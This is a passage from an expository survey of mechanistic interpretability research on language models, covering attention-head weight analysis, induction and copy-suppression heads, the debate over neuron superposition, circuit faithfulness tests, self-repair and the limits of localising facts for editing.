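The same components may do something different on other inputs. Wang and colleagues used their account of the circuit to construct sentences that should make the model predict the wrong name. Since the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, they repeated both names by inserting a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. An extra sentence about John instead of Mary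 had no such effect. These results support the account. But when both names were repeated, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary". This pattern could not occur in the sentences from which the researchers had derived the circuit, and they did not work out how the model handles it.

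## What do the weights of attention heads and MLPs reveal?

Patching measures what a component does on the prompts a researcher has chosen. The component's weights are the same on every prompt, so reading them can reveal the rule it applies, even on untested inputs. Wang and colleagues used path patching to show that the name mover heads in GPT-2 small matter in sentences about two people. Their evidence that these heads copy names in general came from passing the vectors for names through the heads' weight matrices.

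### The two matrices of an attention head

An attention head has four weight matrices, which produce its queries, keys, values and output. They act in pairs. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i, after normalisation. Leaving out constant terms, the score that position i gives to position j is

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

and d is the number of entries in a query. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ, and the head then adds this vector to the stream at position i:

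output(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

An attention head's query-key matrix, W_QK, determines where the head attends, and its output-value matrix, W_OV, determines what it writes when it attends there. With the attention weights fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream, which makes W_OV easier to analyse than W_QK.

Both matrices act on vectors of 768 unlabelled numbers. To express the matrices in terms of tokens, researchers multiply them by the embedding matrix W_E, which has a column for each token, and the unembedding matrix W_U, which has a row for each token. In the product W_U W_OV W_E, the column for "Mary" lists how much the head changes each token's logit when it gives all its attention to a position that holds only the embedding of "Mary". In W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, each entry is the attention score (before division by √d) for one query token and one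 key token. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so each product has about 2.5 billion entries, and researchers need a way to summarise them.

One summary uses eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions that it does not turn. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, the output-value product could take these forms:

| Rows of the matrix | What the head does | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
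| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Raises the token it attends to | 1 and 1 |
| (−1, 0) and (0, −1) | Lowers the token it attends to | −1 and −1 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | Raises the other token | 1 and −1 |

Positive eigenvalues suggest copying but don't prove it, because they guarantee only that the diagonal entries are positive on average. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (2, 3) has both eigenvalues equal to 1, yet a head with this matrix lowers the first token's logit when it attends to that token.

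### Induction on a short sequence

The mechanism that continues repeated text needs two heads in different layers. Consider the sequence A B C A, which the model should continue with B because B followed A before. An earlier head, the previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and writes down which token it found there. After it has acted, the stream holds the following:

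| Position | Current token | Record of the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |

A later head, the induction head, then acts at position 4. Its query comes from the current token, A, and its keys come from the records in the last column. Only position 2 has a record of A, so the head attends there. Its output-value matrix reads the current token at that position, B, and raises B's logit.

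The induction head could not do this alone. Without the previous-token head, nothing at position 2 would match A. The weights that matter are therefore a product of matrices from both heads:

W_Eᵀ W_QK(induction) W_OV(previous token) W_E

Each entry gives the score between a current token and a position preceded by a given token. If the heads implement induction, the largest entries should lie on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same.

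Olah restated this account in terms of features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). When he and his colleagues first analysed these heads in 2021, they had no way to extract features from superposition, so they used tokens and eigenvalues. In the new version, any feature X has two corresponding features. The feature prev(X) means that X was present at the previous token, and say(X) makes the model produce output that would trigger X. A copying head maps X to say(X), and a previous-token head maps X to prev(X). If the previous position already held prev(Y), the previous-token head may copy that too, as "Y was present two tokens back". An induction head has the output-value matrix of a copying head, and its query-key matrix gives a high score when X is present at the query position and prev(X) at the key position.

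The restatement also explains why the token version works best in small models. Token embeddings approximate the features of very early layers, and unembeddings approximate the say(X) features of very late ones. A head in the middle of a deep model may read and write features that resemble neither. Olah offers no experiments, and Anthropic presents the note as informal and preliminary.

According to Olah, an induction head should also match a query preceded by Y with a key that has Y two tokens back, and so compare more than one token of context. This agrees with an earlier experimental finding by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that an explanation of induction accounts for more of the later heads' contribution if it matches several recent tokens instead of one.

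Heads that behave like induction heads are easy to find in much newer models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, can rank the attention heads of Qwen3.5-9B by an induction score and a previous-token score. Researchers usually compute an induction score by giving a model a random sequence followed by a copy of it, then measuring how much each head attends to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence. A head with a high score is only a candidate induction head, because two heads can have the same attention pattern but write different information to the residual stream.

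### A head that suppresses copying

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name in the IOI task. Wang and colleagues could only speculate about why a model would learn such a head. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explained it in *Copy Suppression* (2023) by studying the head's weights and its behaviour on ordinary web text. In a prompt such as "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

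McDougall and colleagues analysed the output-value matrix using the output of GPT-2's first MLP, MLP₀(W_E), in place of the raw token embeddings, because this MLP changes the embeddings considerably. In the matrix W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E), the diagonal entry for a token is the head's effect on that token's own logit. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, this entry was among the ten most negative in its column, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance. A patching experiment would have needed suitable prompts for each of these tokens.

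The researchers used the query-key matrix to test whether the head attends to whatever the model is about to predict. They used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a confident prediction of that token, and MLP₀(W_E) for the keys. The diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72% of tokens. The diagonal stood out much less when they used MLP₀(W_E) for the queries as well. This counts against the explanation that the head simply matches similar vectors, which was possible because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embeddings and unembeddings.

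These calculations assume that a position holds information about only one token, which is never quite true in a running model. The researchers therefore checked the results on real text. Where head 10.7 attended strongly to an earlier token, that token was among the ten that the head suppressed most in 78.24% of cases. They then removed everything from the head except copy suppression. At each position they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that output they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They compared this restricted head with one whose direct effect they had replaced by its average:

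effect explained = 1 − (change in predictions with the restricted head) / (change with the averaged head)

The result was 76.9%. Restricting only where the head reads from gave 95.2%, while restricting only what it writes gave 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part concerns what it writes. The 76.9% figure depends on activations as well as weights, because the researchers applied the unembedding to activations on each prompt to decide which tokens the model was predicting. A version that relied more directly on the query-key weights explained less. Their account also does not predict exactly when the head will suppress a token or how strongly.

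The account partly explains why removing all three name movers in the IOI task barely reduced the logit difference. With the name movers gone, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so the negative heads have nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the model's recovery to this. They also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be its only cause. The backup name movers recover the answer by a different mechanism, which the researchers describe but do not fully explain.

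### Neurons as keys and values

An MLP can be split into terms as well, one for each neuron. In the formula W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, let kᵢ be row i of W₁ and vᵢ be column i of W₂. Then

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x + bᵢ) vᵢ + b₂

where bᵢ is the neuron's entry in b₁. The vector kᵢ is the neuron's key, and the dot product measures how well the stream matches it. The vector vᵢ is its value, which the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. Researchers therefore describe MLPs as key-value memories. Unlike the keys and values in attention, which the model computes afresh for each input, these are fixed weights.

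Suppose a neuron's key responds to the combination "Eiffel Tower" and its value raises the logit of "Paris". A ReLU neuron adds twice its value vector if the match exceeds the threshold by 2, and adds nothing if the match is below the threshold. Multiplying the value by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the neuron promotes directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

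Many current models use a gated design, SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two input vectors, g and u. Its activation is SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. If g · x is 3 and u · x is −2, the activation is about 2.86 × −2 = −5.7, so the neuron subtracts about 5.7 times its value vector. A single neuron can have different effects when its activation is positive and when it is negative, and researchers call these two sides its poles.

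*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron does not mention John. The neuron seems to mix two unrelated subjects when judged by its inputs, even though it promotes the same word in both prompts.

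Combining neurons into a larger account is harder. An earlier neuron with value v connects directly to a later neuron with key k by a weight of k · v. If that weight is 2 and the earlier neuron's activation is 3, it adds 6 to the later neuron's input. With a ReLU, the 6 has no effect if the other inputs sum to −10, raises the activation by 2 if they sum to −4, and raises it by the full 6 if they sum to a positive number. The weights don't show which of these cases occurs on real text, or whether the two neurons are ever active together. The normalisation step also rescales each contribution by an amount that depends on everything else in the stream. GPT-2 small has 9.4 million of these neuron-to-neuron weights between two neighbouring MLPs.

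Researchers can compare the first MLP's keys with token embeddings, but later keys read a stream to which many components have added, and there is no list of what its directions mean. In practice, researchers label a neuron's input by looking at texts that activate it, which works well if those texts have something in common. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, its one key and one value are the sum of several rules, and the weights alone do not separate them.

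### The dispute over superposition

For several years, most interpretability researchers believed that neurons usually have several unrelated roles. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. One neuron in the small language model it studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This view led researchers to train sparse autoencoders, which provide directions to study in place of neurons.

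In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misdiagnosed the problem. His essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, reinterprets the evidence in *Zoom In*. That paper described a car feature that InceptionV1 spread over dog neurons, apparently so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. He also argues that the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

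Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with the same size and training data, but with architectural changes that later designers introduced to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had seemed interpretable. In the retrained network, he found 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition made neurons hard to interpret, the smaller networks should have packed more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, they had neurons for broader categories, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. This is his strongest evidence against superposition in neurons, but it comes from image models.

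For the mixtures that remain, he proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its role step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call the combination arbitrary. Researchers can test this idea by studying training, but it makes "unrelated" harder to define, since a long enough chain of small steps could connect almost anything.

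A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition, as the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, although the directions are orthogonal and there are no more features than dimensions. Polysemantic neurons are therefore not in themselves evidence of superposition, and showing that a layer has no superposition would not guarantee that each neuron has a single role.

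Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two sides, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Her reasons include that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In GPT-2 small, for example, 36,864 neurons all write to a stream of 768 numbers, so their value vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other. If Linsefors is right, neurons may be interpretable individually even though the vectors that pass between them are not.

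### Tests on language-model neurons

Cammarata estimates, from what he calls preliminary audits, that about 90% of the neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B do essentially one job, though many of them also respond to a few related things. He estimates that about 7% do two related jobs and that nobody yet understands 2–4%. These figures depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. The audit tool also made mistakes. It examined only the text before each activation, so it missed that some of the Titanic neuron's seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat".

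The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer evidence. The researchers examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero at every step, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If the loss had been 2, a 2.9% increase would mean that this probability fell by about 6% on a typical token. The result shows that most of the neurons' effect comes from a small share of strong activations, but it does not by itself show that people can understand those activations.

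To test that, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into what they call modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the researchers tested in three ways:

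- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
- **Synthesis.** Models used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

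The detection test is the easiest of these, because even a vague description such as "American places" would distinguish passages about Colorado from most random text. Simulation is harder, because the description must predict activations token by token, but the test covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and claim only that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions.

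Other researchers had independently reached related conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as sparse autoencoders, and used them to trace circuits directly. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one job, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts in different contexts. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that most kept roughly the same meaning, which suggests that an interpretation of a neuron's value vector holds beyond its own layer.

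### Objections to the claim that networks are clean

Several prominent researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting, but it did not change his view of the field much. Cammarata accepts that researchers do not yet know how much combinations of neurons matter. These replies came before the companion study. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), which comments on both the essay and the study, adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows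 whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished architectures, though some of the work probably transfers.

The most detailed reply concerns the number of neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. In the four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number that a researcher would have to explain went up:

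| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

According to the reply, the 92.2% figure also leaves out a shared expert, a part of the model that processes every token and that Goodfire's researchers left untouched. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss.

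Some of the apparent tidiness may also come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective when inneratom-ai measured them only on the tokens the router sent to them. They looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens instead. The check has not yet covered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

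These counts are consistent with the claim that single neurons are legible, but they show that legible neurons alone are far from an explanation of the model. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect description, accounting for one predicted token would still involve about 286,000 of them and their interactions. The counts also do not test Cammarata's 90% estimate, for which inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study.

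## How far does a circuit explain a model's behaviour?

Good descriptions of single heads and neurons explain a behaviour only if those parts together produce it. Researchers usually test this by ablating everything outside a proposed circuit and comparing the output with the full model's. The result depends heavily on the ablation method, and more than one circuit may pass the test.

### The faithfulness ratio

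If m is a metric such as the average logit difference, a common score for a circuit is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

m(empty) is the result when researchers ablate everything. The score is 0 for a circuit that does no better than the empty circuit and 1 for a circuit that matches the model. If m is 4 for the model, 3 for the circuit and 1 for the empty circuit, then f = 2/3, or about 67%. Without the empty-circuit baseline, the score would be 3/4, or 75%. Some studies use this simpler ratio, including the one that reported 87% for the indirect object circuit.

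The score also depends on the metric. Suppose the model and the circuit both give the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in every sentence, and the empty circuit does so in 60% of them. With accuracy as the metric, f = (1 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 100%, even if the circuit's logit difference is well below the model's. Scores can exceed 100% if the ablated parts normally make the right answer less likely.

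Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then retested the indirect object circuit with the simpler ratio. Ablating individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. The score fell when they used activations from a single other sentence instead of an average, and also when they ablated at every token position instead of only at those the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which ablated edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

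The result also depended on whether averaging or division came first. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%, but dividing for each sentence and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%. The original study averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave much higher scores, and that scores for individual sentences varied widely, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single sentences.

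A circuit of edges can also look better than it is if researchers test it as a circuit of components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the accuracy of one set of edges in a 1.4-billion-parameter model rose by 85 percentage points when the researchers also kept every other edge leaving the same components.

Some of these differences are not errors, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that the compiler Tracr built from a known program. The program computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so by this test the edge is not part of the circuit. Setting the activation to zero removes the position information, so by that test the edge is part of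 the circuit. Earlier researchers had run search algorithms with the first kind of ablation but judged them against a "correct" circuit based on the second, so the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

The indirect object circuit can still be a good account of how GPT-2 small chooses between names, given that a name should come next. Replacing activations with their averages over other sentences about people preserves the information that a name should come next. A researcher who also wants to explain why the model produces a name at all should use zero ablation and expect a different circuit.

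### Statistical tests of six circuits

A high score is also hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits of the same size would achieve. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. They began with three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the model as the reverse. The researchers allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
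- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
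|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing repeated text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year ("from 1517 to 15") | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, while the other two trained circuits come from much smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the later-year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

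The equivalence test is strict because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the margin. A circuit that scored very slightly below the model on every input would fail. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it means only that the researchers did not detect a departure from the ideal. They did not measure how often their tests would miss one.

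The circuits did better in more lenient comparisons. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the full model. Ablating any of the four trained circuits also did more damage than ablating the same number of random edges outside it. Shi and colleagues conclude that these circuits are "far from being random subnetworks", which is a much weaker claim than saying that each one is the complete and minimal mechanism.

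Damage from ablation was an unreliable measure. For both GPT-2 circuits, replacing the whole model's activations with counterfactual ones did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This anomaly disappeared with zero ablation.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even if a circuit passes every such test, other circuits may pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for these alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one input is 1.

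The researchers first enumerated the network's subnetworks and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate. A neuron with activations 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four input pairs can be read as OR if everything above 0 counts as true, or as AND if only 2 does. They kept every reading that allowed the later neurons to be labelled consistently. On average, each circuit had 535.8 complete interpretations.

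Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithm to network. Many algorithms compute XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The researchers took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. They tested each match with interchange interventions, which replace an intermediate value with its value on a second input, in both the algorithm and the network, and then compare the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. These causal tests therefore did not establish which algorithm the network used or which neurons implemented it.

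As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations for up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. A perfect circuit did not have to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only in connections that do nothing. The networks are also far simpler than a language model, although Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in their experiments.

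One reply is that an explanation does not have to be unique. If two accounts both predict what the network will do and how it will respond to interventions, either may be good enough for a practical purpose. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable, but anyone who takes this position can no longer claim to have found *the* algorithm. They suggest stricter criteria for researchers who want to keep that claim, including one that requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify any omissions.

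### Different circuits for the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) tests whether finding different circuits for two groups of inputs means that a language model handles the groups differently. It uses a task in which only word frequency varies.

Each input contained five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, so the correct continuation was the target. All the words in an input came from one of four frequency bands, or from a control group that followed natural frequencies. The researchers ran the search algorithm ACDC on three separate samples for each of these five conditions, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

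The circuits differed by band. Two circuits from the same band shared slightly more of their edges than two from different bands, and the circuits for rare words were bigger in the four larger models. To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges that all five conditions shared, added the edges that ACDC had found for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others.

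| Parameters | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones, probably because the model has several routes that can perform the same function. ACDC removes edges one at a time, and small differences between inputs can determine which route it keeps. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that was missing when only the edges found in all five were kept.

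The researchers also took the residual stream at the final position from an input in one band and put it into a run on an input from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted activation at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two inputs came from the same band.

A method that never finds real differences would give the same result, so the researchers included a positive control. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In those six, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

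Some evidence suggests that circuits do specialise by word frequency. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits for more common words reached 71.7% on rarer ones. The study attributes this asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and the asymmetry did not appear in a second task on subject–verb agreement. With mean ablation, circuits in the three largest models gained about 5 to 7 points more on words from their own frequency band. This difference was not statistically significant, but a small amount of specialisation remains possible. The study did not examine specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

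The evidence still supports a claim about the mechanism, but not about a particular list of edges. The circuits' shared core contains a disproportionate number of the previous-token and induction heads that continue repeated text. Hu and colleagues similarly report that, on other tasks, the algorithm stayed fairly stable across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. Researchers can separate stable edges from accidental ones by repeating the search on several samples and keeping the edges that recur. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in the circuits from all three samples in a band, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the other samples.

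### Self-repair and claims of necessity

Redundant routes also make it harder to judge a component's importance by ablating it. If removing a head has little effect, the head may be unimportant, or later components may have compensated for its absence, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports self-repair when whole attention layers are ablated, even in models trained without dropout.

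Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual heads on ordinary training text. Their definition compares the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect:

self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit directly, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The difference of 0.3 is self-repair, the amount by which later components compensate for the missing head. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in later layers, across several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

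Some of this compensation involves no backup component at all. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect

If the original logit is 10, S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Rescaling alone offsets 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

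Another source is neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes. When the head is removed, these neurons have less to cancel, as do the copy-suppressing heads that McDougall and colleagues studied.

A small ablation effect is poor evidence that a component does nothing in normal operation, because the rest of the model may compensate when the component is removed (self-repair). It does show that the model can manage without the component. Rushing and Nanda argue that circuit discovery can tolerate a good deal of self-repair, because it only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if self-repair hides part of their effect. Conclusions about borderline components are less secure. Researchers can reduce the problem by avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation factor fixed or using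 path patching.

Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a zebra finch from singing, but a bird with permanent damage to the same region recovers its song. Sudden silencing stops the song because it disrupts other circuits downstream.

### Locating a fact and editing it

The editing method ROME relied on the idea that the best place to change a fact should be where the model stores it. ROME changes a weight matrix in the MLP of one layer. Its developers chose that layer with causal tracing, the form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores clean activations.

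In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, and for each one compared the causal tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. One such edit would make the model say that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. For example, an edit that raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.82 would score 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8.

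The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Tracing may have added so little partly because there was little variation left to explain, since ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. But those high scores are also a problem for localisation, because edits worked in layers where tracing suggested that the fact was not stored.

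Hase and colleagues tried to restore the connection by changing the editing task. They erased facts, strengthened them, and forced the correct answer when the input contained the same kind of noise that causal tracing uses. Only the last task showed a clear relationship, and even there tracing explained just 3% or so more of the variance. They suggest that the residual stream accumulates information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

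Causal tracing measures which activations carry information about a fact during a run, while editing depends on which weights can change the answer, so "Does Localization Inform Editing?" does not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing also helped to show that MLPs act on facts at the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token. However, many studies have treated a successful edit as confirmation that they had found the right location, which is weak confirmation if edits also succeed elsewhere. The paper's experiments covered short factual prompts and two older models, so they leave open whether localisation would help with other kinds of behaviour.

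### What a circuit leaves out

Even a circuit that is faithful under a clearly stated ablation, has no unnecessary edges and reappears in every search would establish only that the output depends on what one head sends to another, not what that head sends. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state the operation they attribute to a component and predict which later quantities should change when they disturb it, and which should not. The experiments with altered names and positions served this purpose for the indirect object circuit.

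*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that a name mover head can play the same role in differently worded prompts while carrying different internal signals. A diagram of the circuit's heads and edges would not show this difference.

One response is to train models whose circuits have smaller parts. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trains transformers with sparse weights and explains their circuits down to single neurons and single channels within attention heads. The circuits hold across inputs and are often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. But the method produces new models and does not explain existing ones. A commenter on the post asked how it could scale from circuits of a few neurons to something like a model's high-level goals. Researchers who want to know what passes along an edge in an existing model have to study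 its activations.

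## What do probes and the logit lens show?

To find out what an activation carries, a researcher can train a probe to predict some property from it. If the property is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the researcher labels some sentences, runs the model on them and stores the residual stream h at the verb after a chosen layer. A linear probe then computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + c))

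where w is a vector of weights, c is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the subject is plural. Training fits w and c to the labels and leaves the model itself unchanged. The usual score is the probe's accuracy on sentences that it did not see in training. This needs a baseline, because if 70% of the subjects are singular, a probe that always answers "singular" is right 70% of the time.

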